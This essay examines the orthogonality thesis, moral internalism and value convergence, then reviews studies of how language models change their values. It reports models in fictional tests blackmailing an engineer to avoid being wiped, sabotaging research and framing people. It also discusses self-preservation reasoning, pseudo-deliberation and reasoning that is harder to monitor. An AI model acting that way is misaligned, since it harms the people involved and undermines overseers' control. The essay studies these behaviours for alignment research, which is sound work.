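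A superintelligence could declare that killing is wrong, explain why better than any human philosopher, and then turn everybody into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgement. Dung says this is not comforting.

Dung's reply works because this kind of internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. It is necessarily true that no bachelor is married, but a bachelor can still marry, and we then stop calling him a bachelor. Similarly, if nobody can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it, the machine can still carry on making paperclips, but we have to stop describing it as making moral judgements.

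Dung's version of internalism guarantees only some motivation, whereas Häggström's argument requires enough to make the machine act. An internalist could make the stronger claim that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be wrong will refrain from it. Dung can reply as before that a machine that goes on killing hasn't made the judgement. The stronger claim is also hard to believe about people, since it implies that nobody ever does what they sincerely think is wrong.

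Another version concerns knowledge instead of judgement. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, mention a tradition in ethics, including Kant, which holds that really knowing an action is right motivates one to do it. This version seems harder to answer, because we began by supposing that the superintelligence knows what is right. But if such knowledge has to motivate, a machine that isn't motivated doesn't have it, however many correct answers it gives. Then we can't assume that great intelligence is enough to acquire moral knowledge, so the second step of Häggström's argument is in doubt.

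A machine without this knowledge need not be less effective, though it may have a gap in its intelligence. It could still know which actions cause pain, what people will condemn, and which moral arguments will persuade them. It could predict and manipulate people, and run its factories, as well as a machine that had the knowledge.

Dung's reply doesn't work against a causal claim. Suppose good reasoning leads any agent to believe that suffering is bad, this belief counts as a moral judgement whether or not it motivates, and it then produces a motive in every possible mind. A superintelligence would then come to care about suffering. But we would need evidence that all minds work like this, and the meaning of "moral judgement" can't provide it. The claim also implies that nobody could build the single-motive machine. If engineers connected a program that understood ethics perfectly to another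 that ranked plans by how many paperclips they would produce, something would have to stop the second program from ranking plans that way.

### If a belief can motivate by itself

According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs never motivate without a desire. If this is true, learning moral truths would not be enough to change what the paperclip machine does. Bostrom accepted that the theory would support the orthogonality thesis, but argued that the thesis could be true without it.

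The agent may have standing desires strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produce. Learning that it is wrong to hurt people might give the paperclip machine a mild dislike of hurting them. But in the earlier example with no slow factory, the machine kept running the fast one until it was willing to give up more than 20 paperclips to prevent a day of severe pain. This defence assumes that the new belief adds a motive without changing the old one. If recognising that paperclips are worthless removed the desire for them, just as a man loses his desire to drink from a bottle when he learns that it contains petrol, the strength of the desire would make no difference.

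Alternatively, a very intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs. This is more plausible for moral truths than for mathematical ones. A mathematician who denies a theorem is committed to a contradiction that somebody could show her, but the coherent Caligula's cruelty may involve no contradiction, and he would not necessarily make worse predictions than a kind person. If moral mistakes never lead to contradictions or failed predictions, an agent could be extremely good at finding both and still have false moral beliefs, or none.

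Bostrom's third possibility is the alien system without beliefs or desires, to which a theory of how beliefs motivate wouldn't apply.

He also replied to those who think that anyone who fully comprehends the moral facts must act on them. An agent might be excellent at choosing means but lack some other faculty that full comprehension requires. Similarly, a chemist with no sense of smell can know exactly which molecules make a rose fragrant without knowing what a rose smells like.

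These defences are enough to support a thesis about which agents are possible, because each describes a way for an intelligent agent to keep a bad goal, but they don't show that such agents are likely. Critics can also challenge the appeal to missing beliefs or faculties. If a superintelligence by definition outperforms us in practically every field, they can ask why ethics should be the exception.

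### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon press this difficulty against the standard argument that AI threatens human survival, which they reconstruct as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

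They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which human beings have and a superintelligence would have more of. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. On that reading, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, they doubt the second premise, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of this.

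If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first premise. A chess program can beat every human player without knowing that it runs on electricity. It could become dangerous only by thinking about things outside the game, such as its power supply and its opponents' psychology. They regard this ability to take a wider view as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child can also take a wider view and let the child win, because the point is for both of them to have fun.

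Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI suppose that the program could realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström replies that such a thought might be "accessible" to the program in two senses: the program might be able to consider it, or it might be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any thought that we can, but its intelligence also prevents it from accepting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means more important by the program's own goal, then nothing is more important than winning at Go, and the program will reject the claim that something is because it is intelligent.

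"More important" could also refer to some standard outside the program's goal. Häggström's examples are obeying the Ten Commandments, and increasing pleasure and reducing suffering. The program may well discover that killing everyone would do badly by both standards, but it would still need some motive to care about them.

Müller and Cannon's examples support Häggström more than they intended. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who carries out orders, and general intelligence to a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general takes the wider view because she wants to win the war, and she need not ask whether the war is worth winning. In their other example, an adult lets a child win a game because he already cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. Both change what they are doing to serve something else they want. A machine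 that wants only to win at Go could take a very wide view of how to win without finding anything it wanted more.

Still, people sometimes seem to change their final goals by reflecting on them. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is doubtful, since a hunger striker puts a political cause ahead of food. He also suggests that goals and intelligence might be independent in AIs even if they aren't in humans. This is more plausible, but we can't settle it by looking at how people behave.

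### The circularity in Häggström's answer

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors similarly asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal by some more fundamental measure of value, and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its goal would always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than to maximize paperclips.

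He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an agent can have maximizing paperclips as a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he was defending. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, no sufficiently intelligent agent could keep such a goal, and we can't refute that claim by defining a machine that does. Likewise, when we stipulated that no argument would give the single-motive machine a new motive, we assumed that moral knowledge wouldn't either.

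Häggström's conclusion may still be true despite the circularity, but he needs independent grounds for thinking that such a machine is possible. Armstrong's argument about engineers who replace an agent's utility function provides some, because it doesn't assume that the resulting agent would ignore morality. Armstrong asks what would prevent engineers from building an agent that did. Defenders of the Tall Order need to answer him, and the existence of moral truths is not a sufficient answer.

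The argument that AI is dangerous doesn't need the full orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon observe that one could instead add the premise that a superintelligence may lack moral motivation. They think this premise would need a good deal of support and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They are right that the thesis would be unnecessary, but this makes the argument easier to defend, because it then requires only that people might build a superintelligence with a dangerous goal, not that nearly every goal is possible.

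Häggström adds that risk is a matter of probability. Suppose the Tall Order has a 20% chance of being true and would, if true, make every superintelligence safe. Taking it into account would then reduce the risk by only a fifth.

### Learning about the world and learning to be good

Intelligence and morality might also be connected by the way agents acquire them. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) explores the hypothesis that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethical considerations have a common root. If they do, engineers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

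Much of Railton's evidence comes from children. Infants have to rely on their senses and on the people around them before they can check whether either is trustworthy. An infant who refused to trust anyone without proof would never get the experience needed to learn whom to trust. In their second year, children spontaneously help strangers who are struggling with a task, without being promised a reward. By three or four, they will resist an adult's rule that they think is harmful or unfair. Railton also cites evidence that children who are better at understanding other people's minds form better relationships with their peers.

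He thinks cooperation explains much of what human intelligence has achieved. A two-year-old child is said to solve problems alone about as well as a chimpanzee. But two-year-olds can work together on a task and share the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees don't do spontaneously. People build on this early cooperation to develop shared languages and bodies of knowledge that no individual could produce.

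Brain imaging and psychopathy provide some further evidence. Ethical judgement relies heavily on a network of brain regions that people also use for remembering, imagining possible futures and working out what others are thinking. Psychopaths tend to have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and anticipating bad outcomes, including for themselves, which doesn't fit their popular image as brilliant schemers.

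Dung replies that Railton's argument shows at most that a superintelligence would understand morality, not that it would care. This reply is too quick, because Railton's "responsiveness" includes responding appropriately to ethical considerations as well as detecting them, and he suggests that an AI could give other people's goals weight for their own sake. Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that certain abilities can't be had or learned without certain final goals. Railton's hypothesis could be developed into a claim of this kind.

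But the evidence doesn't establish that claim. Railton discusses people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who can be intelligent and successful because they take advantage of others' trust. He points out that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from building one. But an AI could learn from the knowledge that human communities have already produced. It could also make a thousand copies of itself that cooperated perfectly because they all wanted paperclips. Railton's own example is self-driving cars, which would learn faster if they shared their data. Sharing data would require the cars to cooperate with one another, but not to care about pedestrians.

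In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen offers a different argument, based on the frame problem. A system that tried to examine every possible consequence of its actions would never finish. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, a chess game can unfold in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe, and real situations offer even more possibilities. Heylighen argues that values solve this problem by picking out what is relevant, so an intelligence that lacked a rich set of values and judged everything by one goal would be paralysed.

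Chess is also the best counterexample. Programs such as AlphaZero play far better than any human, although their only goal is to win. They do this by learning which positions are promising and ignoring most of the rest. AlphaZero values its queen only as a means to winning, and a paperclip maximizer could likewise learn to track steel prices and human moods because they affected production. The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs many ways of picking out what matters, but these need not be final goals, let alone moral ones.

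Heylighen also argues that language models can't separate knowledge from values, because they learn both from human writing. Yet he holds that they have no inherent values, only preferences acquired in training and goals supplied by their users. If he is right, an AI that learned from people would tend to give answers that people find acceptable. This conclusion covers only AIs built that way, and whether it holds depends on how trained models behave.

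If Railton's hypothesis is true, the engineers most likely to build a superintelligence would probably give it some concern for others while building it, whether or not they meant to. That would be very good news, but it would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible. It also would not show that the AI had reasoned its way out of an earlier goal, because the AI may have developed this concern as it became intelligent, without first having a goal that excluded it.

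### How much would reflective people agree?

Reflection might lead everyone to the same goal, leave nearly every goal as it was, or do something in between. Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an AI's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is. If there were a few dozen resting places, designers would have less choice than the orthogonality thesis allows, but they would still have to start the AI with a goal from which reflection led to a good one.

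Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether people will use advanced technology to create the best possible future, gives reasons to expect limited agreement even among people who reflect with the help of superintelligent advisers. The essay considers whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to have the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought this would happen, and even expected a global dictator to work out what was best and do it.

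People agree about a great deal, such as the value of health and wealth. These things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has enough of them. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences can both support curing malaria. With unlimited technology, the first might want everyone to live in undifferentiated bliss, which the second might think hardly worth having. Moral reflection could also increase disagreement, just as two people who start in the same place will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

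Superintelligent advisers could correct people's mistakes about facts and logic, but people might not want advice about their basic values. Politicians, for example, tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. In one thought experiment, you are buying a birthday present for your partner, but you suspect that after years of ethical reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests deserved special weight. You would probably buy the present anyway.

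They doubt that moral realism would solve the problem. They expect any objective moral truths to strike most people as strange, even alien. If moral judgement internalism is false, people could learn these truths and ignore them. If it is true, people might avoid learning them, as someone might avoid a lecture on how much to give to charity for fear of being persuaded.

A paperclip maximizer would have an even clearer motive to avoid moral knowledge. Suppose it expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if it remains ignorant of ethics and none if a certain argument converts it. It will not read the argument unless somebody offers it enough paperclips to make up for the loss. It can avoid such arguments only if it can recognize them in advance, and it might come across one while studying human beings for some other purpose. Even so, the second and third steps of the Tall Order don't guarantee that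 it will become moral, because a machine that is able to learn the truth may choose not to.

If there are no objective moral truths, Forethought sees even less reason to expect agreement. Two people might both conclude that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and which physical systems should have them. People also have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and simplicity. If no method is correct, careful people could choose different ones and reach different conclusions.

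The expectation that true morality would seem alien is a conjecture, and the whole argument concerns a very demanding standard, achieving most of the value the future could contain. People who disagree about the ideal future may still all oppose turning one another into paperclips. But humans start with far more in common with one another than with an arbitrary AI, so the argument counts even more strongly against expecting all intelligent agents to agree.

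The paper is more optimistic about partial agreement. It considers what might happen if as few as one in a million people, weighted by power, came to hold the correct view and wanted to act on it. This minority might get much of what it wanted by trading, just as a rich collector who loves coins showing Julius Caesar can buy most of them from people who would rather have the money. An AI with a strange goal could also trade this way, provided that people had something it wanted and it couldn't simply take it.

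### Four combinations

Someone who accepts reasons internalism can expect either orthogonality or moral convergence, and so can someone who rejects it. To compare these four positions, suppose the machine has full information and reasons as well as any agent could.

| View of reasons | Orthogonality: the machine can keep its goal | Convergence: the machine adopts moral aims |
|---|---|---|
| Internalism | It has no reason to stop, and it carries on | Its own motives give it a reason to stop, and it stops |
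| Externalism | It has a reason to stop, but it carries on | It has a reason to stop whatever its motives, and it stops |

On Street's account, the coherent Caligula has reason to torture people because of what he values, and no amount of reflection would change this. His case illustrates internalism combined with orthogonality. If Williams was right about reasons, the single-motive machine is in the same position. People can still condemn the machine and try to stop it.

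Smith is an internalist who expected all fully rational agents to converge on the same desires. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, which would have a similar result. If either is right, the paperclip machine would have a reason to spare us, and it would find that reason by deliberating soundly from its own motives.

Parfit's views about reasons are compatible with externalism and orthogonality. He thought that a person can have a reason to avoid agony on a future Tuesday without caring about that agony, and he denied that believing we have a reason must motivate us. A machine could therefore keep making paperclips while knowing that it had a decisive reason to stop. Parfit could call the machine irrational, but it would be no less dangerous.

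The remaining position combines externalism about reasons with the Moral Realism Tall Order. On this view, even before the machine knows or cares about morality, other people's suffering gives it a reason to stop. Learning the moral truth then motivates it to stop.

This last combination resembles Smith's, since in both cases sound reasoning leads the machine to stop. Williams could say that the machine must have been disposed all along to be moved by moral truths, and so had an internal reason. The externalist thinks that an agent without this disposition would still have the reason, which Williams would deny. If convergence is true, every sufficiently intelligent agent has the disposition, so the disagreement makes no difference to what any superintelligence does.

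Switching from Williams's view of reasons to Parfit's is therefore not, by itself, grounds for changing a forecast about the machine. A forecast depends on whether the machine would acquire moral beliefs, how those beliefs would affect its motives, and whether the motives would be strong enough to change its behaviour. An externalist and an internalist could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a machine that kept its goal had a reason to give it up.

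## Language models with many trained values

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, already make moral judgements and act on instructions, so researchers can observe what happens when somebody argues with a model, retrains it or lets it rewrite its own instructions. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a language model is not given a single formula like U = P. A developer first adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until a neural network predicts human writing well, and then trains it to behave as an assistant by showing it good replies or rewarding the good replies it produces. Its behaviour depends on its weights and on its context, the text it is currently processing. The context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever is deploying the model.

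### What could move a language model

Williams's test begins with a list of everything that can move the agent, and it isn't obvious what belongs on a language model's list. The strongest candidates are the dispositions it acquired in training. A model that learned to refuse requests for help with poisoning people will usually refuse in situations its trainers never thought of, whether or not it can describe the disposition. On Finlay's wide reading, such dispositions belong to the model's motivational set, but it is hard to say whether any are enough like desires to count on the narrow reading. The wide reading is easier to apply because experiments can measure dispositions.

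A model asked what it cares about will probably mention honesty, but it may have learned to describe itself this way without learning to be honest. Its stated values are therefore evidence of which values it has, but not always good evidence.

Instructions in the prompt can also direct a model's behavior, but only because training has disposed it to follow instructions. Suppose a prompt tells it to promote a brand of umbrella. The model is like a new sales assistant who cares about umbrellas because selling them is her job, and with a different prompt it would promote raincoats. If it stops talking about umbrellas because a customer is in danger, one of its trained dispositions has outweighed another, and it hasn't given up a final goal.

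It may also be unclear whose motives we are listing. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario that gives an AI the chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that it took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. Models trained on documents about Claude's character still gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. The same network seems able to act as several characters with different motives, so there may be no exact fact about which motives are its own. This would fit Fleming's argument that a motivational set may be indeterminate.

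### Revision, retraining and drift

A model's values might change in three ways, which can look alike to someone who only compares its answers before and after.

| Kind of change | What produces it | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revision by reasoning | The model thinks something through, starting from what already moves it | Good arguments change what it does and bad ones don't |
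| Retraining | Somebody adjusts its weights | The change appears in every new conversation, whatever the model has been thinking about |
| Drift | Text piles up in its context, or its answers vary by chance | Good and bad arguments work about equally well, or it changes without any argument |

An AI would count as reasoning its way to a new goal only if it revised its old goal through reasoning and had been pursuing that old goal for its own sake.

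### Does the written reasoning affect what the model does?

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may help produce the answer, or it may merely accompany an answer that has other causes. Only reasoning that helps produce the answer could be deliberation in Williams's sense.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether models' advice matches the values they profess. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice, and removed any explicit mention of values. For each situation, a model first rated whether advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The model then advised the person twice, once immediately and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. Other language models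 identified the values in each reply, and the researchers scored how well these matched the ratings. A perfect match would score 1 and random ratings about 0.3.

The table gives the scores for a sample of about 500 situations.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

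Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. On the full set of situations, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.451 to 0.422. Rakshit and colleagues also measured how far each reply was from what the model said it would do, up to a maximum of 20 points. A reply that is neutral about a value the model said it would encourage is one point away. GPT-4o's replies were about 3.4 points away without reasoning and 3.6 with it.

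Rakshit and colleagues call this failure pseudo-deliberation, because the model appears to reason from principles but doesn't act on them. They also found that GPT-4o often raised values such as achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its reply, but kept security and universalism more often. They suggest that training may have taught the model to recognise many considerations but to express only the socially acceptable ones.

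The effect of reasoning is small, and a lower score isn't always a failure. A woman might say that security matters, think carefully about a friend's job offer, and advise him to take the risk. Williams counted weighing one value against another in this way as deliberation. GPT-4o may likewise have considered excitement and rightly decided that it mattered less than safety in a particular case. The scoring can't distinguish this from reasoning that had no effect. The models that did the scoring also agreed with human annotators often but not always, so even a perfectly consistent model would score below 1.

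If a model's reasoning controlled its reply, correcting the reasoning should correct the reply. Rakshit and colleagues built an automatic auditor that could repair the reasoning, the finished reply or both. Rewriting only the reply brought it closer to the target values than repairing the reasoning did, and did so more reliably. This fits the suspicion that the reasoning has limited influence, but the auditor's design weakens this evidence. The auditor found mistakes using the same method that the researchers used to identify values in the replies, so rewriting a reply until it passed the audit was bound to raise its score.

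None of this shows a model revising its values. The ratings were the standard throughout, and the replies departed from them with or without reasoning. This is closer to drift than to a change of mind, and it occurred in the advice a model gave in conversation, not in its actions.

Newer models may do more of their thinking where nobody can read it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could still be deliberating, as a person can without speaking. But to learn which route led it to a conclusion, an observer would have to look inside the network, which Lindsey's team is trying to do.

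### Six models rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave models tools to change their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that no further change would help. When it adopted a prompt, it left a note for its successor, and the process repeated.

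Stroganov tested six models in three modes, each with different instructions. In freedom mode, the model was given no goal and could use the tools in any way or do nothing. In happiness mode, its task was to make itself happier. In improvement mode, it had to make a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant. He ran each model three times in each mode, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Runs normally ended after 20 prompts if the model hadn't stopped by then.

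The table shows how many runs each model ended by its own decision. The numbers in brackets are the prompts it had reached when it stopped.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 (1, 1, 3) | 3 of 3 (2, 3, 10) | 3 of 3 (1, 2, 2) | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 (1, 2, 7) | 3 of 3 (3, 4, 6) | 3 of 3 (1, 1, 2) | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 (6, 10, 10) | 3 of 3 (6, 6, 20) | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
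| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 (3, 4, 5) | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (11) | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 (4, 15) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 (2) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 |

The results depended more on the model than on the mode. The two Claude models always stopped, usually within a few prompts, and rejected about 70% of their own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected under 4%. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue to 101 prompts, and the model still hadn't stopped. Grok-4's three improvement runs ended at 18 or 19 prompts because they reached a technical limit on context length, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped later.

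The models that kept going did so in different ways. For its fiftieth prompt, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, changed words such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded", and described the result as a remarkable evolution. Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list of things to promote and called this a genuine step forward. In happiness mode, GPT-5.1 gave itself more and more permissions, such as permission to be glad that it exists, until one prompt had 2,813 words. Gemini-3 Pro became "The Weaver", rejected that identity because a tapestry is dead and cannot grow, became "The Gardener", and later became The Weaver again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead cut one prompt from 269 words to eight.

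To test whether the changes in improvement mode affected the models' answers, Stroganov generated new answers to some of the models' own test questions under the old and new prompts. The same model then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. A judgement counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons. In 18 comparisons, GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the old prompt eight times and the answer from the new prompt three times. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the answer from the new prompt in seven of 10, but most of the Claude models' gains came from writing a prompt where there had been none. Stroganov left out Gemini-3 Pro because the model was no longer available.

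The models' stated values changed much less than their prompts did. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as a value in the first or last prompt in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too for every model except GPT-4o, where it appeared in four. No model listed deceiving people, manipulating them or gaining power as a value. The shared values were already in the first prompts, so the models didn't discover them by rewriting. The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after using them in an earlier prompt.

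The experiment didn't test whether the shared values were evidence for goal preservation, because the models never had to give anything up to keep a value. Their weights also stayed the same, so a model that rewrote its prompt was more like an employee rewriting her job description than a machine editing its utility function. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. Training had probably supplied the values that the prompts expressed.

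Stroganov acknowledges that he measured the wording of the prompts, not how the models behaved under them. GPT-4o kept its vocabulary of values for a hundred prompts while its answers showed no detectable improvement. Every model started with training, and perhaps hidden instructions, that he couldn't see. Each model had only three runs in each mode, so one different result would change its rate by 33 percentage points. Claude, one of the models he studied, also helped write the paper.

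Most of what he observed is drift, especially in GPT-4o's synonyms and Gemini-3 Pro's returning characters. The Claude models come closest to revision by reasoning, since they tested their drafts, found most of them no better and stopped. But they were revising instructions to suit values they already had, which is reasoning about means. They weren't very careful about it either, since in 631 notes from improvement mode, no model considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

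### What happens when somebody argues with a model

Unlike Stroganov's experiment, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) exposed models to disagreement. The researchers asked a model a question, had another model try to change its answer, and then asked the question again. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, which one model would accept and another refuse. The researchers wrote the dilemmas using 39 moral principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*.

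In a debate, the two models took opposite sides and each tried to convince the other. In a persuasion task, only one model argued, for ten rounds, using a particular technique such as supplying information or citing the views of prominent people ("elite cues"). The researchers also measured behaviour by asking the model what it would do or giving it a task in which its choice of tools implied a position. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's position changed.

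| Model | Stated view after debate | Behaviour after debate | Stated view after information | Stated view after elite cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 42.2 |

Some of these changes may be revisions. A model that overlooks a patient's right to refuse treatment should reconsider when another model points this out. But a model that responded mainly to reasons would presumably change more often after receiving information than after hearing who agrees with it. DeepSeek V3.1 changed its stated view slightly more often after hearing what prominent people thought (elite cues) than after receiving information, and GPT-OSS-120B changed equally often after each. Claude Sonnet 4 looks more discerning in the table, but its behaviour changed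 more often after elite cues (43.9% of cases) than after information (37.8%).

The persuading model also argued against whichever side of a dilemma the other model had first favoured, and GPT-5 changed its stated view in most cases. Unless its first answers were usually wrong, many of those changes can't have been corrections. Random variation probably doesn't explain them all either, because GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions on 51 political questions after researching political topics itself. But moral dilemmas may be harder to answer consistently.

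Models' stated positions also changed without anybody arguing with them. Geng and colleagues had models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, and Grok-4's stated positions changed in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5's in 13.5%. Such texts can contain good arguments, so these changes too may include some revision.

These results are best described as drift, with an unknown amount of revision mixed in. The experiment would be more informative if the persuader sometimes gave an argument with a hidden mistake, because a model that was revising its views would resist the bad argument, while a drifting model would accept good and bad arguments alike. The changes came from text in the context, not from new weights, so the same model would start a new conversation with its original dispositions unless something carried the old text over. Geng and colleagues worry about this carryover because assistants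 increasingly have memories that last across conversations.

Practice in moral argument may not solve the problem. According to *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), models that reward themselves for moral argument become decisive but easily swayed.

### Training a model with reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment by changing the weights. Anthropic's researchers had found this problem in models from several companies. In fictional scenarios, a model with a strong goal sometimes did something seriously wrong to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the three tests Kutasov and colleagues used, a model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

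They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its behaviour by discussing its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this material, the rate fell to about 1%.

In another set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice that agreed with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The AI in these examples had no dilemma of its own and nothing to gain. Training on 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) of this advice had the same effect as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of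 its behaviour.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Further training with rewards didn't undo improvements of this kind.

One of the blackmail scenarios shows how training can change a model's deliberation. The AI's instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they could no longer serve American interests once they were gone, so they had to stop him. This is Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, produced by real models. After training on the advice, the model considered blackmail and rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. It concluded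 that having a goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it", and accepted being wiped.

In Williams's terms, both models may have reasoned soundly from their existing motivations. The prompt gave them the same goal, but training had given the second model dispositions that outweighed it. The second model's reasoning about Kyle could be genuine deliberation, but it reached a different conclusion because of retraining from outside.

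Claude Sonnet 4 itself wrote the advice it was trained on, then revised it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the revision, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of 1%. So the model that sometimes chose blackmail could already explain very well why it shouldn't, and training on its own explanations changed its behavior.

The change in Claude Sonnet 4 could count as partly a revision by reasoning if the model already had a sound deliberative route to better behaviour and training made it more likely to take that route. But a model can write an excellent explanation of a principle that doesn't motivate it, and people chose the constitution, decided which replies to use and adjusted the weights. Brophy (2025) points out in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that training methods of this kind rely on fixed principles written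 by humans, which the model can interpret but not revise.

Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work. Perhaps explanations help because they identify what matters about a case. A model that sees only refusals could learn to refuse when a story contains an executive and a compromising email, whereas one that also reads about coercion can apply what it learned to other stories. On this view, reasons improve training even if the model never weighs them and decides to change.

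These results are better than character training often achieves. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Similarly, when Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on scenarios like the test, the models did well on the test but didn't improve on separate audits. They also note that their tests cover a limited number of situations and that their experiments mostly used smaller models. A trained value may therefore be more like a person's habit of being honest at work than like general honesty. If so, in step one of Williams's test, a motive observed in one context may be missing from the list in another.

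### Why agreement among models proves little

Stroganov's six models came from four companies, and all of them professed clarity, curiosity and honesty. The companies trained their models on similar human writing, and then trained them again to be assistants that people would want to use. The models' agreement therefore doesn't provide six independent pieces of evidence that intelligent agents converge on the correct moral aims.

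A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the shared training matters. Suppose moral convergence has a 20% chance of being true, and six models have a 95% chance of agreeing on honesty if it is true and, because their training is similar, a 90% chance if it is false. Their agreement then raises the chance of convergence only from 20% to about 21%. If the six had learned from unrelated sources, and had only a 1% chance of agreeing if convergence were false, their agreement would raise it to about 96%.

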